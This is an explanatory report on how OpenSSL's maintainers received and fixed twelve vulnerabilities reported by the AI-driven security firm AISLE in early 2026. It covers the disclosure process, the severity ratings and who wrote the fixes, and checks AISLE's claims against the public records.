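# How OpenSSL's maintainers received AISLE's AI-generated vulnerability reports in 2026

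## OpenSSL, AISLE and how security flaws are reported

OpenSSL is an open-source software library for secure communication over the internet. A library is code that developers use in their programs instead of writing their own. Programs use OpenSSL to encrypt data, check the certificates that identify websites, and handle the related file formats. Many operating systems include a copy, so a flaw in OpenSSL is present on very many machines whose owners have never heard of the library.

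On 27 January 2026 OpenSSL released fixes for twelve such flaws. AISLE, a company that searches for flaws with an AI system, had reported all twelve, and OpenSSL's leaders publicly praised the reports. One day earlier, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had announced the end of their bug bounty because they were worn out by worthless AI-generated reports. The bounty had paid outsiders for valid vulnerability reports.

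### Who runs OpenSSL

The OpenSSL Foundation and the OpenSSL Corporation run the project together. The Foundation mainly serves non-commercial communities, and the Corporation mainly serves commercial ones. OpenSSL's *New Governance Structure and New Projects under the Mission* (2024) describes them as independent and co-equal. Each has its own board of directors, and the two boards replaced a single Management Committee, which the project dissolved in 2024.

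OpenSSL's staff is small given how much depends on the library. AISLE says in a customer story about the Foundation that it has seven engineers. That count excludes the Corporation's people. AISLE calls the two organisations "coequally responsible" for securing the library. According to the same story, Matt Caswell is currently the Foundation's executive director and principal software engineer, and Tomáš Mráz is its chief technology officer. Both men appear throughout these events, and both also answer technical questions on the project's mailing lists. Mráz was still signing e-mails as the Foundation's public support and security manager in September 2025.

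Maintainers review, accept and release changes to an open-source project. OpenSSL calls them committers, and its policy requires at least two committers other than the author to approve every change. The Foundation or the Corporation can grant the role. To keep it, a committer must have written or reviewed at least ten merged changes in the previous two quarters, according to OpenSSL's bylaws. So even a correct report with a finished fix takes time from at least two people in a limited pool.

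### From private e-mail to public advisory

Most security researchers and software projects follow a practice called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately, the maintainers prepare a fix, and both sides publish on an agreed date. Until then they keep the flaw secret, a period called the embargo, because a description of an unfixed flaw is more useful to attackers than to anyone else.

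OpenSSL wrote its first security policy a few months after Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw that let attackers read the memory of web servers (SecurityWeek, *OpenSSL Details Internal Handling of Security Issues*). The project has revised the policy since. In *Address some of the issues with the security policy*, Mráz (2026) logged changes on 17 June that included a clearer threat model and adjusted severity levels. The wording in force at the January release therefore differed in places from today's. The main steps are older, and most of them appear in the project's posts and e-mails from 2015 to 2025.

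A report starts as an e-mail to a private address. The security officer, a role that rotates among engineers every two weeks, handles it first. OpenSSL's *Security Officer Duties* (2025), a page on the project's GitHub wiki, explains that the rotation is meant to bring fresh perspectives and prevent burnout. The officer also monitors the public channels, where some reporters mistakenly post what they should have sent privately.

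The officer then triages the report, making a first assessment of whether it is real, whether it concerns security and how serious it is. The officer ignores spam, sends an explanation to anyone who has reported something harmless in good faith, and suggests that anyone who has found an ordinary bug file it publicly on GitHub. The officer promptly acknowledges all other reports.

The officer has a ready-made reply to some complaints, such as those about directory listings on the project's websites, missing e-mail authentication records and servers that reveal their software version. None of these concerns the library's code, and an experienced reader can dismiss them in seconds. A false report about how a particular function handles memory takes far longer to dismiss, because somebody has to read the function to find out that the report is false. That work made AI slop, the maintainers' name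 for machine-written reports that are plausible, unverified and wrong, such a burden elsewhere.

Reports that are not rejected go to the Security Response Team, which includes people from both organisations and committers who have volunteered. The team can privately bring in outsiders who would help. It must also decide whether the problem falls within OpenSSL's threat model, the set of attacks the library is supposed to withstand. OpenSSL's current *Security Policy* excludes hardware flaws, attacks that measure a machine's power consumption, and crashes that affect only the command-line tool. The project may still fix such a problem, but it will not issue a CVE, the public identifier for a recognised vulnerability.

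The team next rates the flaw's severity and writes or reviews a fix. OpenSSL's code repository is public, so anyone who watches it can work backwards from a fix to the flaw. In September 2025, Mráz (2025) announced in *New OpenSSL Releases* that security fixes would follow in a week, and gave no details beyond the highest severity, Moderate. Martin Bonner of the security firm Entrust replied that a colleague had needed only 15 minutes to find the change that was almost certainly the cause, and asked why the project was being so coy. Caswell and Mráz answered that the fixes were not in the public repository. Mráz wrote that OpenSSL never merges a fix for anything above Low severity before the release, so the colleague had most likely found a repair to some ordinary bug.

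Mráz's message was a prenotification, an advance warning of a security release. The public version usually goes out one week ahead and gives the date, time and severity. Selected organisations usually get more details two weeks ahead, including the patches. These are mostly makers of operating systems that include OpenSSL, along with open-source projects derived from OpenSSL that give it advance notice in return. OpenSSL may also add organisations with which it has a commercial relationship. It gives this earlier notice because many sites use the copy that came with their operating system, so they are safe only once the vendor has an update ready. OpenSSL can remove an organisation from the list for leaking the information.

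On release day, the project publishes the new versions with an advisory that describes each flaw and lists the affected versions, who found the flaw and who wrote the fix. Release day is normally a Tuesday. OpenSSL's *Another Face to Face* (2018) explains that the project chose Tuesday so that nobody would have to give up a weekend to deal with a new CVE. The January 2026 release was also on a Tuesday.

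### The four severity levels

OpenSSL rates flaws on its own scale, and the rating decides how much secrecy and hurry a flaw receives.

- Critical flaws affect common configurations and are likely to be exploitable, for instance to steal a server's private keys from a distance. They are very rare. OpenSSL's *Security Policy Update on prenotifications* (2020) names CVE-2016-6309, from 2016, as the last one up to then.
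- High flaws carry less risk, perhaps because they affect less common configurations or are harder to exploit. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.3* gives this rating to CVE-2025-15467, one of the January twelve. A malicious message in CMS, a format for signed and encrypted data, can make the library write past the end of a block of memory.
- Moderate covers flaws that can only crash or stall a program, flaws in less commonly used protocols, and flaws that an attacker can exploit only locally. CVE-2025-11187, also from January, involves faulty checks on a PKCS#12 file. The advisory, which Mráz (2026) discussed the next day on the oss-sec mailing list, points out that applications seldom accept such files from strangers, since people mostly use them to store private keys.
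- Low flaws typically need several unlikely conditions at once. With CVE-2026-28388, published in April 2026, a malformed list of revoked certificates can crash a program. The program must first have switched on an optional check, the certificate or the main revocation list must carry a particular extension, and the attacker must be able to supply the malformed list. OpenSSL rated it Low because it cannot lead to anything worse than the crash.

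Under its current policy, OpenSSL keeps High-severity flaws private for at most a month when it controls the timing, and Moderate ones until the next scheduled release. It changed how it handles Low-severity flaws twice in 2026. In March, before either change, it put the fix for a Low-severity flaw in its public repository and left the new release for later (OpenSSL, 2026).

OpenSSL added the top severity level, Critical, later. Until then the highest level was High, which covered everything from a crash to an attacker running code remotely. OpenSSL's *New severity level, "Critical"* (2015) describes the problem this caused. When the project announced an upcoming "High" fix without giving details, users and journalists jumped to conclusions.

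These ratings often disagree with CVSS, the scoring system from 0 to 10 that security products and news reports tend to quote. OpenSSL does not use it, on the grounds that CVSS takes too little account of how varied the library's uses are and how likely any given configuration is to be affected. The gap can be enormous. Fort, in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, mentions a flaw that OpenSSL rated Low and the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored at 9.1, which is Critical on the CVSS scale. (A zero-day, in AISLE's usage, is a flaw that the maintainers did not know about before the report.)

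### What a CVE from OpenSSL establishes

AISLE's case for its system rests largely on a count of CVEs, so it matters who assigns them. The CVE Program authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities to assign the identifiers, and each has the first opportunity to do so within a defined scope. OpenSSL is the authority for its own library. A June 2026 record in the database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists OpenSSL as the publisher and gives the project's own rating, "Low", where other records have a CVSS score.

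In July 2026 AISLE also became a numbering authority, at first only for its own products. In August it announced a wider scope (AISLE, 2026), which covers other people's software only where no other authority has more specific coverage. OpenSSL's library has such an authority, so AISLE could not number its own findings there in January and still cannot. For each of its OpenSSL CVEs, people outside the company had to agree that the flaw was real and fell within the threat model. They had some reason to be strict, since every CVE they grant means an advisory to write and an update for users to install.

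A CVE is good evidence that a single reported flaw is real, but weaker evidence of how reliable the reporter is, because a CVE count includes only the successful reports. If one company sent OpenSSL twelve good reports and another sent twelve good reports along with two hundred false positives (reported flaws that turn out not to exist), both would have twelve CVEs, though the maintainers would feel very differently about them. A CVE also doesn't establish how the flaw was found. OpenSSL's entry for CVE-2025-15467 credits "Stanislav Fort (Aisle Research)", a person at a company. OpenSSL had no need to verify that an AI system found the flaw, so the evidence for that is mostly AISLE's word.

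### AISLE

According to Evertiq's *Cohere to acquire AISLE to advance cyber-resilient sovereign AI* (2026), AISLE was founded in 2024 and is based in Prague. It also has a base in San Francisco. The company worked out of public view until mid-October 2025. Its launch announcement (AISLE, 2025) introduced three founders. Ondrej Vlcek, the chief executive, had run the antivirus company Avast, where he started as an intern, according to The Next Web. Jaya Baloo, the chief operating officer, had led security at Rapid7, Avast and the Dutch telecoms company KPN. Stanislav Fort, the chief scientist, had held research roles at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Stability. The investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

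By the time of the launch, AISLE had found three of the four CVEs in OpenSSL's September 2025 release, so the maintainers had already dealt with AISLE when they received its later reports.

Nearly everything known about how AISLE's system works comes from the company. AISLE calls it a "cyber reasoning system" and describes a loop in which it scans code for possible flaws, triages what it finds, writes a patch and checks the patch. Fort says that the system uses several AI models, and argues that the engineering and security expertise around them matter more than the strength of any one model. The company says that people choose the targets and oversee the system but do not do the searching. On prominent projects they also review reports and fixes before submission, though the company says this review rarely changes anything. Outsiders cannot test that last claim, which matters because senders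 of AI slop skip human review.

According to Fort, when an OpenSSL advisory names an AISLE researcher as the developer of a fix, the AI system generated the patch and the maintainers accepted it unchanged or with small changes. He counts ten such fixes among the 20 OpenSSL CVEs that AISLE had collected by April 2026.

OpenSSL and AISLE have since begun to work together more closely. According to AISLE's customer story, the Foundation adopted the system for its own use after the January release. A maintainer can now tag AISLE's account in a comment on a pull request, a proposed change that can be reviewed before it is merged, and the system looks for flaws and suggests repairs. Fort credits AISLE's earlier work on pull requests with stopping several flaws during 2025. He also notes that OpenSSL lists the company as an in-kind supporter, alongside IBM. AISLE presents the OpenSSL work to prospective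 customers as proof of what its product can do.

AISLE is no longer an independent company. In October 2026, the Toronto AI firm Cohere said it had signed a letter of intent to buy AISLE but did not immediately reveal the price (Deschamps, 2026, *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle*). On 10 November, AISLE announced that the purchase was complete and that it would serve customers as Cohere Cyber from then on. Cohere confirmed the completion three days later. Vlcek now leads the new cybersecurity business, Baloo is responsible for security across Cohere, and Fort heads Cohere's research on AI security.

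## The twelve reports behind the January 2026 release

### Three flaws in August 2025

AISLE started searching OpenSSL's code with its system in August 2025. Between 9 and 18 August, Fort reported three flaws that OpenSSL accepted as vulnerabilities. OpenSSL published fixes for them on 30 September, in a release that covered no other vulnerabilities. AISLE says it found three of the four OpenSSL flaws of 2025. Those four are all the OpenSSL CVEs with 2025 numbers up to that autumn.

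CVE-2025-9230, which Fort reported on 9 August, was in the code that decrypts password-protected CMS messages. The decrypted data starts with a four-byte header, and the first byte gives the length of the key that follows. The library should have checked that the data was at least as long as the key plus four bytes, but it subtracted the four bytes instead of adding them. A malformed message could therefore make it read up to eight bytes too far and write up to four bytes too far. In *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025*, Fort (2025) dates the mistake to late 2009. OpenSSL rated the flaw Moderate, partly because people very rarely use this kind of encryption in CMS.

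On 16 August Fort reported CVE-2025-9232. When OpenSSL copied a certain kind of internet address, it left out the zero byte that marks the end of the text, so a later search could run past the end of the copy and crash the program. The crash could happen only if an attacker controlled the address and the user had set a particular environment variable. OpenSSL rated the flaw Low.

Fort reported CVE-2025-9231 on 18 August. On 64-bit ARM processors, the time OpenSSL took to produce a signature with SM2, a Chinese signature algorithm, depended slightly on secret numbers. Someone who timed many signatures very precisely might be able to work out the private key. Fort had measured the timing differences but had not tried to recover a key over a network. OpenSSL does not directly support SM2 certificates in TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, but users can add that support themselves. OpenSSL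 rated this flaw Moderate too.

According to Fort, OpenSSL assigned the three CVE numbers on 20 August, two days after the last report. OpenSSL released the fixes 52 days after the first report, 45 after the second and 43 after the third.

The credits for these fixes help interpret the January ones. OpenSSL's advisory credits Fort as the developer of two fixes and as joint developer, with Viktor Dukhovni, of the fix for CVE-2025-9230. The Linux distribution openSUSE (2026) includes OpenSSL's patches in its own package, along with the author and date recorded for each by the version control program Git. These records, however, list Dukhovni as the author of the patch for CVE-2025-9230 and Mráz as the author of the other two. All three patches are dated within a 34-minute period on the evening of 11 September. In both of his patches, Mráz noted that Fort had supplied a proposed fix.

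OpenSSL seems to credit the person who worked out a fix, even when someone else added it to the code. This is consistent with Fort's account, in which OpenSSL used the one-line repair for CVE-2025-9232 unchanged, adopted AISLE's approach for CVE-2025-9231, and kept the logic of the repair for CVE-2025-9230 but rewrote it more clearly.

### The January timetable

Also on 11 September, Fort reported the first of the flaws that OpenSSL fixed in January. The last two reports arrived on 8 January 2026, less than three weeks before the release. The table below follows OpenSSL's corrected advisory and is sorted by report date. All the reporters listed work for AISLE except Hamza, a security researcher from Metadust.

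| CVE | Flaw | Severity | Reported | Reporter | Fix credited to | Days to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-11187 | Unchecked values in a PKCS#12 file | Moderate | 11 Sep 2025 | Stanislav Fort, later with Petr Šimeček; separately Hamza | Tomáš Mráz | 138 |
| CVE-2025-66199 | Excessive memory use with compressed certificates | Low | 8 Nov 2025 | Tomas Dulka, Fort | Dulka, Fort | 80 |
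| CVE-2025-68160 | Write past the end of a buffer in line-by-line output | Low | 1 Dec 2025 | Šimeček, Fort | Fort, Neil Horman | 57 |
| CVE-2025-15468 | Crash on an unknown cipher in the QUIC protocol | Low | 13 Dec 2025 | Fort | Fort | 45 |
| CVE-2025-15469 | Signing tool ignores data after the first 16 MB | Low | 13 Dec 2025 | Fort | Viktor Dukhovni | 45 |
| CVE-2025-15467 | Write past the end of a buffer when reading a CMS message | High | 14 Dec 2025 | Fort | Igor Ustinov | 44 |
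| CVE-2025-69418 | Unencrypted last bytes in OCB mode | Low | 16 Dec 2025 | Fort | Fort | 42 |
| CVE-2025-69419 | Write before the start of a buffer when reading a name in a PKCS#12 file | Low | 16 Dec 2025 | Fort | Norbert Pócs | 42 |
| CVE-2025-69420 | Crash on a malformed timestamp response | Low | 16 Dec 2025 | Luigino Camastra | Bob Beck | 42 |
| CVE-2025-69421 | Crash when decrypting a malformed PKCS#12 file | Low | 21 Dec 2025 | Camastra | Camastra | 37 |
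| CVE-2026-22795 | Crash when parsing a malformed PKCS#12 file | Low | 8 Jan 2026 | Camastra | Beck | 19 |
| CVE-2026-22796 | Crash when verifying malformed PKCS#7 data | Low | 8 Jan 2026 | Camastra | Beck | 19 |

The first version of OpenSSL's advisory to the oss-security mailing list covered only ten flaws. Mráz sent the corrected version 29 minutes later, which added the two flaws from 8 January. The project's permanent list, *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, has all twelve and gives the same credits.

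Seven of the twelve reports arrived in nine days, from 13 to 21 December. The patches for eleven of the twelve flaws are even closer together, dated from 7 to 12 January in openSUSE's copies. The patch for CVE-2025-11187, which had been waiting since September, has the same date as the patch for CVE-2025-69421, which Camastra had reported on 21 December. OpenSSL also reserved at least one of the CVE numbers at about the same time. MITRE's *CVE-2025-69418* (2026), the official record for the flaw in OCB mode, shows that OpenSSL reserved the number on 6 January, three weeks after the report.

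It looks as though the maintainers came back from the holidays and worked through the whole pile in about a week. If so, the last column of the table mostly measures how long before that week a report happened to arrive. It is a poor guide to how hard a flaw was to fix. (Git's dates have limits here. They show when someone first recorded a patch, and there may have been earlier drafts, including AISLE's own proposals.)

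The January release did not include a fix for CVE-2026-28386, another Low-severity flaw, although AISLE reported it on 6 January, two days before the last two reports in the table. According to Fort, OpenSSL published the fix on 7 April, 91 days after the report.

The January release also took much more work than the September one. OpenSSL supports several versions of the library at once, and a fix must go into every affected version. If a fix counts once for each version it went into, the seven versions released in September contained 16 fixes (OpenSSL, 2025), and the seven released in January contained 63. The two oldest versions are available only to customers who pay for premium support.

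Six of the ten Low flaws can do no more than crash a program or make it waste memory. With CVE-2025-66199, for example, an attacker could make a server or client set aside about 22 megabytes for a single connection. Two others corrupt memory, but an attacker is unlikely to control the circumstances that trigger CVE-2025-68160, and can write only a single zero byte with CVE-2025-69419.

In the remaining two, the cryptography itself failed without crashing or warning the user. CVE-2025-15469 was in a command-line tool for signing files. With some algorithms, the tool signed only the first 16 megabytes of a file but reported success. If the recipient checked the signature with the same tool, anyone could have changed the rest of the file without either side noticing. The check would have failed if the recipient had used the OpenSSL library instead.

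CVE-2025-69418 affected OCB, a method that encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes and protects it against tampering. On processors with built-in support for encryption, OpenSSL processed all the full blocks but did not move its position forward. The code for the leftover bytes therefore started again at the beginning of the message, leaving the last 1 to 15 bytes unencrypted and unprotected. The flaw affected only programs that call certain low-level functions directly. TLS does not use OCB, and most programs that do use it go through a higher-level interface that avoids the problem.

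*AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (Fort, 2026) dates three of the twelve vulnerabilities to between 1998 and 2000, and traces CVE-2026-22796 to SSLeay, the 1990s program that OpenSSL grew from.

### CVE-2025-11187 and the report from Metadust

The flaw that waited longest is also the only one of the twelve that OpenSSL credits to somebody outside AISLE as well.

Besides the private key, a PKCS#12 file includes a check value that reveals tampering. To verify it, the program derives a key from the user's password. With PBMAC1, one method of doing this, the file specifies the derived key's length. OpenSSL set aside 64 bytes for the key and never checked that the specified length would fit. An attacker could therefore enter a larger number to make the library write past the end of the space, and could choose how far. That would crash the program and might, depending on the computer's other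 defences, let the attacker run code on it. The library also failed to check the type of the salt, a value in the file that is used with the password to derive the key.

Fort reported the problem on 11 September, and Hamza reported it independently on 14 October. Fort and Šimeček sent a follow-up report on 21 November. Mráz's patch, dated 8 January, adds 16 lines that reject a file if the salt has the wrong type or if the key length is missing, not positive or above the limit.

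Neither the advisory nor the patch explains why this took four months. Fort first reported the flaw 19 days before the September release, when the patches for that release already existed, so his report probably came too late. The November follow-up may mean that the first report covered only part of the problem, since the CVE combines two separate mistakes, but this is a guess. The wait is consistent with OpenSSL's current policy of holding Moderate flaws for the next scheduled release.

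In the January post, Fort jokingly congratulated Hamza on "representing humanity" in the race. OpenSSL's credits don't show how Hamza found the flaw, so Hamza may have used AI too.

Two parties had found the same flaw within five weeks of each other, so an attacker could have found it too. The release was still 105 days away when Hamza's report arrived, and keeping the flaw secret would protect users during that time only if no attacker found it. Maintainers also had to spend time reading the duplicate report and recognising that it described a flaw they already knew about.

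### Which fixes were public before the release

OpenSSL's rule against merging fixes before a release, which Mráz described in September 2025, applies only to vulnerabilities above Low severity. The High and Moderate fixes should therefore have stayed private until the release, but the ten Low ones may have been merged earlier. Mráz had also written that security fixes always mention the CVE number.

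openSUSE's copies of the patches offer a way to find out. When OpenSSL merges a change through a public pull request, the commit message (the note stored with the change) ends with the names of the reviewers and a link to the pull request. Three of the Low fixes have those lines. The fix for CVE-2025-69419 came from pull request 29376, and a single patch from pull request 29582 fixed both CVE-2026-22795 and CVE-2026-22796.

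The other seven Low fixes have no such lines, and neither do the High and Moderate fixes, which Mráz's rule would have kept private. So OpenSSL most likely kept those seven private as well. Two of the seven also refer to numbered issues in a separate OpenSSL repository called "srt", the initials of the Security Response Team. openSUSE's log entry for the update is timed at 14:04 UTC on 27 January, four minutes after the publication time in MITRE's record. That is too little time to prepare twelve fixes, so openSUSE's developers must have had the patches in advance, as prenotification allows. All this evidence is circumstantial, since a missing line in a commit message doesn't prove that a fix was secret, but it is consistent.

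The commit messages for the three public fixes contain nothing to alert an attacker. Pócs described the change for CVE-2025-69419 as a check of a function's return code. None of the messages includes a CVE number, despite what Mráz had said in September, probably because nobody had yet classified the changes as security fixes. Pócs's patch dates from 11 December, and OpenSSL's advisory gives 16 December as the date of AISLE's report. Beck's patch for the other two flaws dates from 7 January, and the report from 8 January.

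The public record does not show why Pócs's patch predates AISLE's report of the flaw. OpenSSL may have fixed what looked like an ordinary bug, and AISLE may then have recognised from the public change that attackers could have exploited it. AISLE may instead have mentioned the problem informally before sending the report that OpenSSL counts, or its system may have found the flaw independently at about the same time.

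Beck's patch is better documented. On 16 December Camastra had reported CVE-2025-69420, where the library read data as one type without checking that it was that type. In his private patch for it, Beck noted that the report concerned one function and that a second had the same mistake. In the public patch, he wrote that it included fixes from LibreSSL, a separate project derived from OpenSSL, and others "found by a scan" for the same pattern elsewhere in the code. On that evidence, a maintainer looked for similar mistakes after one AISLE report and fixed two more flaws, later numbered CVE-2026-22795 and CVE-2026-22796, the day before AISLE reported them.

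The dates are weaker evidence than they seem, however. Beck's private and public patches have the same recorded time, down to the second, so Beck presumably split one piece of work in two. Git normally keeps the original date when someone later edits or splits a patch, so Beck could have added the fixes for these two flaws after Camastra's report on 8 January.

This affects how much can be concluded from the count of twelve. OpenSSL lists AISLE as the finder of all twelve flaws, and it is best placed to know who reported what. For nine of them, the dates are fully consistent with that. For the other three, AISLE may have been the first to recognise a security flaw in code that OpenSSL was already repairing. That is useful work, and arguably the reason users received a warning rather than just a quiet bug fix, but it is less impressive than finding a flaw that nobody else had noticed. Similarly,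 Fort writes that CVE-2026-22796 went undetected for a quarter of a century, but Beck's note suggests that LibreSSL's developers may have fixed it first. Beck does not say when they made the change or which of the mistakes it covered.

### Who wrote the fixes

OpenSSL credits AISLE's staff with five of the twelve fixes. They share credit for one of the five, the fix for CVE-2025-68160, with OpenSSL's Neil Horman. OpenSSL's developers wrote the other seven, including the fixes for the flaws rated High and Moderate.

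In its blog post about the January release, AISLE gives the same figure of five fixes that went directly into OpenSSL. It also makes the broader claim that in each case its proposals "either informed or were directly adopted by" the OpenSSL team. In its press release, AISLE is more cautious, saying only that OpenSSL incorporated its researchers' patches "in several cases".

The figure of five matches OpenSSL's records. As in September, Git attributes all five patches to OpenSSL's own people, here Daniel Kubec, Igor Ustinov, Neil Horman, Norbert Pócs and Andrew Dinh. Ustinov noted that Dulka and Fort had proposed the patch for CVE-2025-66199. The other four patches do not mention AISLE, so the evidence for those is the credit in the advisory. It is still good evidence, since OpenSSL had no obvious reason to give away credit for its own work. Fort's later claim that the maintainers took AISLE's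 patches with little or no change is harder to check, because AISLE sent its proposals privately and outsiders cannot compare them with the finished patches.

The four fixes OpenSSL credits to AISLE alone are short. The fix for CVE-2025-15468 adds two lines that stop the function if it has not found a matching cipher. The one for CVE-2025-69421 adds five lines that do much the same when data is missing. CVE-2025-66199 needed six lines to reject a certificate above the configured size limit, and CVE-2025-69418 needed a few lines to move the library's position forward after the full blocks. The fix AISLE shares with Horman is larger and replaces a simple copy with a loop that writes out stored data whenever space runs short.

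Dukhovni's fix for the signing tool shows why a maintainer might prefer to do the work personally. To make the tool report an error when a file is too large, Dukhovni rewrote a helper function that a second tool also used, then adapted both tools to it, changing about 50 lines in four files. This required deciding how the tools should behave, which is naturally up to the project. But the size of a fix does not fully explain who wrote it, since Beck's fix for CVE-2025-69420 changes only two lines and the fix for the High flaw is hardly longer.

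The broader claim, that AISLE's proposals influenced every fix, is much harder to support. AISLE had used the same sentence in October 2025 about the three September flaws, where it was well founded because OpenSSL's credits name Fort on all three fixes. For January, the claim is plausible for most of the seven fixes that OpenSSL developed itself, since a good report with a suggested repair would influence almost anyone who read it. But "informed" is vague enough to include a maintainer who read a proposal and then did something quite different. The claim looks weakest for the three flaws whose patches are dated earlier than AISLE's reports. Pócs's patch for CVE-2025-69419 is dated five days before AISLE's report, so AISLE's proposal can hardly have informed it unless AISLE and OpenSSL had already been in touch about the problem.

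AISLE still made a substantial contribution. Most people who report a flaw do not supply a fix that the project can use, and OpenSSL accepted five from AISLE in a single release. But OpenSSL's maintainers had to review every proposed fix, write or finish the patches, look for the same mistake elsewhere, and apply the fixes to as many as seven versions.

### Flaws fixed before any release contained them

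AISLE also reported problems in code that OpenSSL had not yet released. In its January blog post, AISLE counts six such findings and says that OpenSSL fixed each one before the faulty code appeared in any release. The post does not identify them. Fort's post from the same day describes four and gives a pull request number for each:

- Pull request 28300 concerns the code for OCSP, a protocol for asking whether a certificate is still valid. The program could release the same block of memory twice, which can corrupt memory.
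- Pull request 29707 concerns a label that programs can attach when they encrypt with RSA. OpenSSL copied the label incorrectly, so a program could release the memory twice or go on using it after releasing it.
- Pull request 29395 concerns functions that send or receive several network messages at once. A missing parameter would crash programs that used them with an older style of callback (a function that the program supplies for the library to call).
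- Pull request 29397 concerns the command-line tool that creates certificate requests. It did not always set the proper access permissions on the files in which it saved private keys.

AISLE's count of six findings and Fort's count of four do not necessarily conflict, because Fort may have listed only examples. But Fort's summary also gives the total as four, and the other two findings remain unidentified.

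Fort dates the findings to 2025. For pull request 29707, that can be true only of the discovery. GitHub numbers pull requests in the order they are opened, and 29707 comes after Beck's 29582, which contains a patch from 7 January 2026. So 29707 was probably opened in January, shortly before the release. The OCSP problem is the best documented of the four. Fort described it in October 2025 and quoted a commit message in which OpenSSL credited Fort with reporting it and proposing a fix.

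None of the six has a CVE, presumably because no released version was ever vulnerable. They therefore have no public severity ratings, which makes it hard to judge how serious they would have been. Attackers can sometimes exploit memory errors like those in the OCSP and RSA code. The callback problem, as Fort describes it, would have crashed programs even without an attacker.

A flaw caught at this stage takes the maintainers far less work than one that reaches users. They fix it in code they are already working on, without an embargo, advisory or prenotification, and they do not have to repair older versions.

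## One report from start to finish: CVE-2025-15467

CVE-2025-15467 was the only one of the twelve January flaws that OpenSSL rated High. Operating system vendors and government agencies kept their own records of it, so its handling is easier to trace than that of the other eleven. A month after the release, OpenSSL corrected its description of the flaw.

### A length that nobody checked

The flaw was in OpenSSL's handling of CMS, the format for signed and encrypted data. The best-known use of CMS is S/MIME, a standard for encrypted e-mail. An encrypted CMS message includes the settings the recipient's program needs to decrypt it. One of these is the initialization vector (IV), a value that changes with every message so that encrypting the same text twice gives different results. The IV is not secret, and whoever creates the message chooses it.

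OpenSSL copied the IV into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it would fit. If an attacker sent a message with an IV that was too long, the library wrote past the end of the block. That could crash the program, and might let the attacker run code on the machine. The flaw concerned AEAD ciphers, such as AES-GCM, which encrypt data and also protect it against tampering. The library copied the IV before it checked for tampering, so an attacker didn't need a valid key.

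CVE-2025-15467, the most serious of the twelve flaws, was also one of the younger ones. It affected OpenSSL versions 3.0 to 3.6 but not the older 1.1.1 and 1.0.2, and version 3.0 came out in 2021. AISLE's article about it, *OpenSSL Stack Overflow*, opens by mentioning other OpenSSL bugs that had been hidden since 1998.

### 44 days

OpenSSL's advisory gives the dates of the report and the release, and three other records help date what happened in the weeks between. MITRE's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026), the official record, shows when OpenSSL reserved the number. The patch by Ustinov (2026), *Correct handling of AEAD-encrypted CMS with inadmissibly long IV*, includes the dates recorded by Git. The bug entry from Red Hat, which sells a widely used version of Linux, is *CVE-2025-15467 openssl* (2026), and it shows a date by which one outside organisation knew about the vulnerability.

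| Date | Days after the report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2025 | 0 | Stanislav Fort of AISLE reports the flaw |
| 6 January 2026 | 23 | OpenSSL reserves the CVE number |
| 11 January | 28 | Igor Ustinov writes a test for the flaw |
| 12 January | 29 | Ustinov writes the fix |
| 16 January | 33 | Red Hat opens its entry, with the advisory text and the release date |
| 20 January | 37 | Tomáš Mráz announces publicly that a High fix is coming |
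| 27 January | 44 | OpenSSL releases the fix |
| 10 February | 58 | Jan Lübbe reports that a second message type is affected |
| 25 February | 73 | OpenSSL corrects the advisory |

Today's policy sets a one-month target for High flaws when OpenSSL controls the timing. One month after Fort's report was 14 January, so the release was 13 days late by that standard, although the policy may have been worded differently in January.

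Ustinov's patch is dated 12 January, two days before the month was up, so the overrun came after the fix was written. Most of the overrun was probably due to prenotification. OpenSSL usually gives selected organisations two weeks' notice, which would have started on 13 January. Red Hat's entry from 16 January confirms that at least one vendor had the advisory text 11 days before publication. The maintainers also had to review the fix and apply it to five versions of the library in that period.

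The two aims are hard to meet together because giving vendors two weeks' notice in a one-month process leaves the maintainers only a little over two weeks to confirm a flaw, judge its severity and fix it. In this case, they would have had to finish by 31 December.

The reason the fix took 29 days is less clear. The fix adds two lines to the working code and removes three, so writing it can't have taken long, although understanding the problem may have. The Christmas holidays fell during that period, and Fort's report was one of seven that AISLE sent in nine days. The first visible step, reserving the CVE number, came on 6 January, but the maintainers may have done much before then, since triage is private.

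Bundling the fix with the other eleven may also have delayed it. OpenSSL could have released it alone, but users and vendors would then have had to update twice within a few weeks. However, bundling does little to explain the wait after 12 January, because the patches for the other flaws are dated 12 January or earlier. No source states OpenSSL's reasons for the timetable, when the project settled on the High rating, or whether AISLE had any say in the release date.

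The advance notice brought faster updates. Red Hat had an update for its newest system 19 hours after OpenSSL published the flaw. The speed mattered because others were already working out how to exploit the flaw. CVEfeed's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026), a page that collects public information about the flaw, lists a project created on GitHub on 28 January that demonstrated the crash, and one created on 30 January for running commands.

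Other products took much longer. Red Hat's entry lists an update for one version of OpenShift, its platform for running applications, as late as 19 March, 51 days after the release. OpenSSL had taken less time than that to get from the report to the release.

### High, 8.8 or 9.8

In the advisory, OpenSSL explained its ratings for the Moderate flaw and most of the Low ones, but not for CVE-2025-15467. For that flaw, it wrote only that the chance of an attacker running code depends on the protections built into each system, and that the flaw was nevertheless "a severe risk".

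The flaw was probably not rated Critical because OpenSSL reserves that rating for flaws that affect common configurations and are likely to be exploited. This one endangered only programs that process CMS or similar messages from untrusted sources, which an ordinary connection to a secure website does not involve.

Exploiting it for more than a crash was also difficult. AISLE itself wrote that an attacker would have to get around several common protections and would probably need a second vulnerability to do so. In *Potentially Critical RCE Vulnerability in OpenSSL*, Ouzan (2026) reported that researchers at the security company JFrog had run code by exploiting the flaw, but added that real attacks might face the same obstacles. Running code was therefore possible, but OpenSSL based its rating on the judgement that it was not likely in common situations.

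Outside organisations rated the flaw as more severe than OpenSSL did. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave it a CVSS score of 9.8 out of 10 on 29 January, and Red Hat gave it the same score. CVSS classes scores of 9.0 and above as Critical. The German technology news site heise used that label in its headline, *OpenSSL: 12 security gaps, one allows malicious code execution and is critical*, and noted in the article that OpenSSL had rated the flaw only "high".

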